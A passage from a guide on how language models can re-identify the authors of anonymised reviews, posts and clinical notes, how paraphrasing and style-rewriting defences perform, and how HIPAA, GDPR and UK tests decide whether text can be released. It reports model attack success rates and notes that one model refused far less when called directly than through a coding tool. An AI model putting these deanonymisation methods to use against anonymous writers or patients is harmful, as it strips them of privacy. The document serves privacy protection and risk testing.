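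Writers can therefore roughly check their risk of being identified by asking several models how familiar they are with the writer's name or username. A low rating is only partly reassuring, because the risk also depends on the model and on how long it reasons. On Reddit accounts that Fable rated as a little familiar, its accuracy in identifying the writer rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest, though there were only 19 such accounts. On accounts it rated as unfamiliar, accuracy rose from zero to 8%.

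A model would probably not recognise the Skerrin doctor's writing, because the doctor has published nothing. A colleague who has the doctor's old notes could still compare their style with that of the anonymised text.

The texts in this study had not gone through a redaction system. The researchers removed bylines, usernames and similar direct clues from the texts published online, but left other clues, such as citations of the writer's own work. The 55% figure therefore does not measure how often a model could identify who wrote a properly redacted review.

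### Separating style from subject

A reviewer's field narrows the candidates before style is considered. Fable identified one *Nature Sustainability* reviewer partly from the phrase "primarily a wellbeing researcher", which a careful redactor would remove. Its stated evidence also included a specialist opinion about economic growth and happiness, which is the substance of the review, and British spelling with slightly foreign syntax, which is style. Self-citations are an even stronger clue. Only 106 of 1,559 journal reviews cited the reviewer's own work, but Fable named the reviewer for 80% of those and 17% of the rest.

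To find out how much a text's topic alone reveals about who wrote it, Desai and colleagues gave Opus only the topic. For papers, they asked it which researchers work on the problem, and for reviews, they asked who had reviewed the paper.

| What Opus received | Right name for 34 research papers | Right name for 789 journal reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Five keywords | 12% | not tested |
| Title and abstract of the paper | 53% | 2% |
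| Full text of the paper or review | 76% | 28% |

A paper's subject is a strong clue to who wrote it but a weak clue to who reviewed it. The gain from using a review's full text comes only partly from style, because the text also contains the reviewer's opinions, favourite methods and knowledge of earlier work. For ICML reviews, the explanations given with correct answers tended to mention technical reasoning and earlier research, while those given with wrong answers tended to comment on the review's form.

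Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, tested subject matter as a clue on its own. Their models saw only a paper's title and abstract and had to pick its author from five experts in the field. Even without clues from style or citations, the models narrowed the choice to a few people more efficiently than human readers did. Gloire and Mitra attribute this to lasting habits in how researchers frame problems, which rewording cannot hide.

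### What a paraphrase hides from a language model

Desai and colleagues tested paraphrasing as a defence. Gemini 4 Argon rewrote each text twice, with instructions to make the author's style harder to identify while keeping the meaning, and Opus then tried to name the author. The table includes 398 mostly unpublished reviews that six researchers contributed.

| Texts | Named from the original | Named after paraphrase (average of two) |
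|---|---|---|
| Reviews from six researchers | 41.2% | 15.6% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Journal reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.3% |
| Research papers | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Paraphrasing prevented more than half of the identifications in the six researchers' reviews but only about a tenth of those in papers, where the subject is the stronger clue. It also protected well-known writers poorly. Of 34 stories by writers Opus rated very familiar, it identified the writer of 32 before paraphrasing and of 27.5 on average afterwards. The study did not test Fable, its strongest attacker, on the paraphrased texts, so the remaining risk is probably higher than these figures show. Paraphrasing had a similar weakness in the interviews, where it kept facts that a web search could find.

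Texts that a detector labelled AI-written were much harder to attribute. Fable identified who wrote 3.5% of such journal reviews, compared with 45.4% of those labelled human. Having a language model write the text may hide the writer's identity better than paraphrasing does, particularly if the model also supplies the opinions. But reviewers who do this may also have published less, which could make them harder to identify, and the study did not separate the two explanations.

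Fable's refusals offer little protection. The model gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 when they called the model directly. Deleting old posts does not help against models already trained on them.

### Rewriting aimed at the writer's habits

The software in *I Am No One* is more targeted. It uses a small language model to profile the sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation of five texts by the author. The model then rewrites each text to suppress those features. The paper tested the rewrites against an attacker, a classifier trained on the originals, and measured the attacker's success by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

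| Rewriting method | Attacker's F1, ten bloggers | Attacker's F1, nine writers of Google reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 77 |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 37 | 29 |
| Instruction to write neutrally | 24 | 23 |
| Instruction with the author's profile | 26 | 21 |

The simple instruction to write neutrally hid people about as well as the profile did, so a clinic could start with the instruction. When the attacker retrained on rewritten reviews, its score rose from 21 to 35. The choice of model also matters, since the attacker still scored 49 on the blogs when a different model did both the profiling and the rewriting.

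Rewriting a text to hide its writer's style can also change its content. One blogger mentioned reading an article about "human stupidity", which the rewrite changed to a piece about "human behavior patterns". In a patient's complaint or an interview, losing content this way could matter more than losing the writer's style.

Some data are useful only if they keep the voice. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, wanted to share students' forum posts for research on teaching software, which has to cope with the way students really write. Their system, SEAMS, makes each post sound like a type of student instead of one student:

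1. Language models reduce the post to bullet points for its content and a template for its structure.
2. The software finds 20 posts in a similar style and divides them into five groups, with no student in more than one group.
3. A language model writes five versions of the post, each imitating one group.
4. The software adds a little random noise to the average style of the five and releases the version closest to it.

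Human raters judged SEAMS closer to the original writer's style than three other rewriting methods in 67–71% of comparisons, though they often disagreed. Classifiers trained on its rewrites scored at most 1.8 points lower than those trained on real posts. SEAMS made all three authorship attackers less successful on all three sets of posts. On the university posts, however, an ordinary paraphrasing method hid the writers better but kept less of their style. It is hard to hide writers while keeping their style, since the attackers use the same resemblance that the raters were asked to find. SEAMS also leaves names and other personal details in place, so a university would have to redact those separately.

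Repeated machine translation can also hide a writer's style. According to *Occluded Oculus* (2026), it does this by losing some meaning in each round, which makes it a poor choice for a clinic note. The same work describes using a locally run language model to rewrite a text in the voice of an invented person. The prompt asks for that person's background as well as their voice, so the output could contain false facts.

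An average score can also hide failures for individual writers. *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that paraphrasing protects some writers better than others. It proposes finding the features that identify each writer and naming them in the prompt. Anyone protecting a small group should therefore test the result for each writer.

### Many texts by one writer

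Rewriting texts one at a time can leave a pattern that shows only when an attacker reads them together. In *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026) split the posts of each of 250 Reddit users into two bundles, and a neural attacker tried to match the bundles from the same user. With eight original posts in each bundle, the right user was always among the attacker's top eight guesses.

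Their system, AAST, generates several rewrites of each post and discards the half closest in style to the original. It then chooses among the rest by how they change the whole bundle:

> score = α × similarity to the user's other bundle − (1 − α) × similarity to other users' bundles

The lowest score is best. Suppose α is 0.5. A rewrite with a similarity of 0.8 to the same user and 0.6 to everyone else scores 0.10, and one with similarities of 0.7 and 0.65 scores 0.025. The system chooses the second because it looks less like the same user and more like everyone else.

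Ma and colleagues compared AAST with two earlier systems: KiP, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to hide style, and JAMDEC, which generates many rewrites with small models and filters them. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which gives the attacker 100 points if the right user ranks first, 50 if second, 25 if fourth and so on. With 16 posts in a bundle, the attacker averaged 92.7 after KiP, 54.7 after JAMDEC and 39.8 after the better version of AAST. With a single post, the attacker averaged 2.2 after another version of AAST. Even the best system therefore protected people much less as posts accumulated.

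AAST used the attacker's own style model to choose its rewrites, which favours it in this comparison. AAST also did better than the other two against an independent attack based on short sequences of letters. Neither this study nor the tests of *I Am No One* and SEAMS used a current frontier model as the attacker, so their scores provide little evidence about the attack on a single text.

KiP sometimes broke words into fragments, and JAMDEC often lost the point of a post. AAST kept the main events, but those events can still identify the writer. Making one user's posts resemble other users' may also lead an attacker to blame the wrong person, especially in a small community.

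If a clinic replaces each doctor's name with a fixed code, an attacker can use the code to group the notes by author. The clinic can leave the code out if the fracture study does not need to know which notes share an author.

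## Deciding whether a text can be released

An attack test shows how many people an attacker identified. The clinic then has to decide whether that number is low enough to release the text, which depends partly on the law and partly on what the test could have missed.

### The legal tests

| Rule | When a text passes |
|---|---|
| HIPAA, list | The hospital has removed 18 types of identifier and knows of no way to identify the patient from the rest |
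| HIPAA, expert | A qualified expert finds the risk of identification "very small" and documents why |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Nobody concerned has a reasonably likely means of identifying the person |
| UK data protection law | The chance that a motivated intruder identifies someone is sufficiently remote |
| UK standard for health data | At least five people share every recorded combination of details |

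HIPAA's list includes places smaller than a state, all parts of a date except the year, and ages over 89. A hospital following it would delete Marian Tolley's name, the island, and the day and month of her fall, but could keep "52". The last item on the list is any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code, which arguably covers "the only vet on the island". The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining details could identify the patient. If its own attack test has identified Tolley, the hospital presumably has that knowledge and can no longer rely on the list for her note.

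HIPAA's expert alternative is closer to the tests in the previous sections. An expert estimates the risk that an expected recipient could identify the patient from the text and other reasonably available information. The risk must be "very small", but HIPAA does not define this as a number, so the expert has to choose a threshold and defend it.

Under the GDPR, the same text can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. *EDPS v SRB*, decided by the EU's Court of Justice in September 2025, concerned comments that the EU's bank resolution agency, the SRB, had passed to a consultancy with codes in place of names. The court held that such data are not automatically personal for a recipient who cannot identify anyone from them. But it also held that the SRB's duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected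 the comments. A clinic's redacted notes could therefore be anonymous for a university that cannot identify the patients and still be personal data for the clinic, which has the originals and must tell its patients that the university will receive the notes.

Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, the likelihood of identification need not be zero, but it must be insignificant in practice, because identification is impossible, is against the law, or takes disproportionate time, cost and labour. The means a recipient could use to identify someone include hiring a specialist. If the university analyses the notes under the clinic's instructions, the notes count as personal data for the university too. The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the final version may differ.

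In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a test to the GDPR that depends on who holds the data. The member states' compromise text of May 2026 deletes it, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Negotiations were continuing in June. Until a new law passes, the existing definition applies as the court interpreted it.

The draft guidelines give three criteria, which roughly match the kinds of test described earlier.

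| Criterion | What violates it | Useful test |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | a combination of details that only one person in the data has | counting the notes that share those details |
| No Linkage | matching a note to other information about the same person | attacks with a candidate list or web search |
| No Inference | learning something about one person that depends on the data | guessing personal facts from the text |

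Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous. If the data fail any of them, they may still be anonymous, but the clinic has to investigate further. Detailed notes nearly always fail the first criterion, because hardly any two patients have the same story. The result for text therefore usually depends on whether anyone could connect the unique note to a person.

For the inference criterion, the EDPB suggests comparing what an attacker can learn from the data with and without the person's record. If the attacker would guess osteoporosis for any 52-year-old woman who breaks a hip in a minor fall, the guess rests on general medical knowledge and does not violate the criterion. The criterion is violated if the attacker becomes sure of the diagnosis only when Tolley's note is in the batch.

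In the UK, the ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* requires organisations to use the motivated intruder test described earlier. It now lists generative AI chatbots among the obvious sources an intruder may use, along with libraries and the electoral roll, so a test without a language model no longer meets the guidance. For valuable data such as confidential files, the tester should also consider intruders who have specialist skills or are willing to break the law. The ICO is reviewing the guidance because of a 2025 change in UK law.

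The ICO considers how likely it is that someone would want to identify the people in the data, while the EDPB warns against relying on a lack of motivation, because motives are hard to prove and change over time, and some identifications are accidental. The EDPB's position is safer now that a language model may identify someone without being asked to.

Krčo and colleagues took the threshold in RAT-Bench from recommendations that include the UK health standard of k = 5. Like any k-anonymity rule, this standard is harder to apply to a note than to a table, because missing an identifying detail in the note makes the count of matching people too high.

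### The fine on IQVIA

A recent Italian case shows how a regulator applies these tests. The health data company IQVIA held records on about a million patients of 800 general practitioners and used them in studies, some for pharmaceutical companies. IQVIA considered the records anonymous, but Italy's data protection authority fined it €7 million on 23 September 2026. According to the EDPB's summary, *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), the main reason was that each patient had a permanent code, which connected years of diagnoses, prescriptions and tests with the patient's sex, year of birth and location. These linked records made it possible to single patients out and potentially identify them by reasonably available means.

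The database also contained direct identifiers for about 3,370 patients. Doctors had typed them into free-text fields, which the extraction software did not clean (Hennis, 2026, *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*). Only 0.34% of the patients were affected, so a redaction tool with an excellent average score could still miss identifiers like these. Under the EDPB's draft, even a few identifiable people make the whole dataset personal data unless the holder treats the unsafe records separately.

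Two risk assessments had rated the database as low risk, one of them using a method based on k-anonymity. According to Hennis, the authority replied that k-anonymity covers only some of the attributes and can leave a risk of singling people out. IQVIA had also commissioned both assessments from a company in its own group. The ruling in *EDPS v SRB* did not help IQVIA, because IQVIA had designed the data collection and was not just a recipient.

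IQVIA has reserved the right to appeal, as Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026) reports. France's regulator separately fined the company €5 million after rejecting a similar claim of anonymity, according to GRC Report's *France's Privacy Regulator Calls IQVIA's Bluff With €5 Million Health Data Fine*.

Most anonymised text has no patient code, but consistent surrogates like those in the Erlangen hospital study can work like one, letting a reader collect all the letters about one person. A clinic that does not need to follow patients over time should choose new surrogates for every document.

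### What a test with no identifications proves

Suppose an attacker tries to identify the people in 53 randomly chosen notes and fails every time. If the true share of identifiable notes is p, and the notes are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁵³. The highest plausible p is the one at which the chance falls to 5%. For n notes,

> upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 53 notes the one-sided limit is 5.5%. The earlier limit of almost 7% for the same result comes from a two-sided interval, which allows for error in both directions. A one-sided limit is usual when the only concern is that the risk may be higher than it looks, but the tester should state which kind a report uses.

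| Random notes attacked, none identified | True rate could be as high as | Identifiable notes in a collection of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | 5.5% | 5,500 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 990 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 100 |

The limit assumes that the tester picked the notes at random, and it applies only to the attacker in the test. A stronger attacker might identify people in the same 53 notes. Attacking every note in the batch removes the uncertainty from sampling, but not the uncertainty about future attackers. An automated attack costs little to run, so a clinic with a few hundred notes should usually test them all.

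A low percentage can also represent many people. The 3.4% rate in Anthropic's interviews represents 43 people, and the 0.094% rate in the test of Google's search data represents about 93. A report to whoever approves the release should give both the rate and the number of people.

### Counting everyone whom any attacker found

Testers who run several attack models often report the average success rate. Suppose three models each identify four patients from 100 notes. The average is 4%, but if no two models identified the same patient, 12 patients are identifiable. Someone who wants to find a patient can run all three models, so 12% is the figure that matters. In the AgentDoxx test of interviews with masked names, the average and combined rates were at least 23 percentage points apart.

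Attackers can also be right by luck, and adding attackers makes this more likely. If 12 attackers each choose a name at random from a list of ten, there is a 72% chance that at least one will be right (1 − 0.9¹²). With a list of 200, the chance is 6%. A real intruder would have up to 12 different names and no way to tell which was right. Both regulators disregard such lucky guesses.

The tester should count a person as identified if any attacker names them with high confidence or finds outside evidence for the match. The same rule applies to repeated runs of one model. A model that identifies a person in 30% of its runs has an 83% chance of identifying them at least once in five independent runs.

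### When the text cannot come back

A good test result applies only to today's attackers, and the Reddit authorship test showed how quickly newer models can do better. According to the EDPB, the likelihood of identification typically rises over time, and anonymous data become personal again once that likelihood is no longer insignificant. The ICO warns that public data are almost impossible to retract if people later turn out to be identifiable. The clinic can retest its own copy, but it cannot change the copies that strangers have downloaded.

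New information can have the same effect without any new technology. In an ICO example, a public authority answers a researcher's yearly request for statistics on a programme three times. It refuses the fourth request because the programme now has fewer participants, and a high-profile event has led to press coverage and given people a reason to look for them. However, the authority has already released the earlier answers.

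The EDPB recommends a safety margin for this reason. A test can include this margin by giving the attacker more information than an outsider is likely to have now, such as the full patient list or a collection of local newspaper articles. If the text fails, or the clinic does not want to take the risk of publishing it, the clinic has several alternatives.

| Option | What researchers get | Main remaining risk | Can the clinic stop it later? |
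|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | nearly complete notes | a user recognises a patient, or a copy leaks | yes, except for leaked copies |
| Statistics | counts and averages | someone combines several tables | no |
| Short summaries | the main facts of each case | a rare case is still recognisable | no |
| Synthetic notes | realistic text with similar overall patterns | real details reappear, or rare cases disappear | no |
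| Heavier redaction | less of every note | a stronger attacker uses what is left | no |
| Informing patients | the same text | unchanged | only before release |

**Controlled access** means approved researchers work with the notes on a system run by the clinic or a trusted third party. The ICO says good access controls can allow more detail to stay in the data. Contracts can forbid identification, but the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban like a legal one, because the parties can change or ignore it. It wants contracts used only to supplement technical measures. The system should also block language models from searching the web.

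Statistics are much safer than notes, but comparing separate tables can reveal information about an individual. In an EDPB example, one report shows that a company's six engineers earn €550,000 in total. Another shows that five of them earn €480,000, so the sixth earns €70,000. A clinic could make the same mistake by publishing the number of osteoporosis cases for all the northern islands and then for all of them except Skerrin.

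**Summaries** did well in RAT-Bench, but the clinic has to test them like any other text.

**Synthetic notes** are generated by a model trained on real ones. The EDPB notes that someone who already knows a few facts about a patient may be able to learn others from them, so synthetic notes are not automatically anonymous. Strict differential privacy in training limits this risk, but it also makes rare cases hard to reproduce, and a medical study may need those cases.

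Heavier redaction is the simplest option if the study needs few details. It makes sense to remove everything the study does not need, even details no attacker has used. The clinic should then check that the facts the study needs are still in the text, because another round of redaction may have removed them too.

**Informing patients** lets them refuse or say less, but it does not make the text any safer. The EDPB tells organisations not to call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable. The ICO suggests consulting patient groups about possible harm, since staff may misjudge what a patient would find damaging.

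### A decision on 600 notes

Suppose several island clinics, including Tolley's, want to publish 600 notes on hip fractures, one per patient, for anyone to download. The figures that follow are invented. The study needs each patient's sex, ten-year age band, fracture and bone scan result. Because the notes would be public, possible attackers include neighbours as well as strangers with a web-search agent.

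A language model on the clinics' own computers rewrites the notes, and the clinics remove all codes for patients and doctors. Tolley's note now reads:

> A woman in her fifties slipped at home in 2025 and broke her left hip. A bone scan showed osteoporosis.

The clinics count how many notes share these details. The batch has 24 women in their fifties, 11 of whom broke the left hip, but only three of those fell in 2025. Three is below the threshold of five. Since the study does not need the year, the clinics delete it from every note, which leaves 11 matching notes. They also check that the scan results within the group differ, since a shared diagnosis would reveal Tolley's.

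Three web-search agents that played no part in the rewriting then try to identify the patients in all 600 notes. They identify four, three and five patients with high confidence, or nine different patients in total. The average per agent is 0.7%, but the combined 1.5% is the figure to report. Most of the nine had unusual accidents that a local newspaper had covered, such as a fall from a ferry.

Withdrawing those nine notes would still leave recognisable patients in the other 591. The clinics have also asked a nurse who lives on one of the islands to read 60 randomly chosen notes. The nurse recognises two patients, neither among the nine, from facts that any neighbour would know. At that rate, about 20 patients in the whole batch would be recognisable, and the one-sided 95% upper limit is 10%, or about 60 patients. Even if the nurse had recognised nobody, the limit would have been 4.9%. The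 agents could not have found these patients, because the neighbours' knowledge is not online.

The clinics should not publish the notes. Under the GDPR, they cannot call the batch anonymous if neighbours may read it, and an expert working under HIPAA could hardly call the risk very small. Another round of rewriting might hide the two patients the nurse recognised, but it would not show which of the other 540 notes a neighbour could recognise.

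The study needs only four facts per patient, so the clinics can publish one table of counts instead of the notes. They merge age bands until no count is below five, and do not publish a second table by island. Researchers who need the wording of the notes can apply to read the rewritten versions on a controlled system that blocks downloads and web access. The clinics treat these versions as personal data, so they need a legal basis for sharing them and, for health data on this scale, should first assess the risks to patients. They repeat the re-identification attacks before admitting a new group of researchers and whenever a much stronger model comes out.

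They also tell the patients, and avoid the word "anonymous". The notice could read: "We have removed your name and changed details that could identify you. Approved researchers may read the result on our system. Someone who knows you well might still recognise you."
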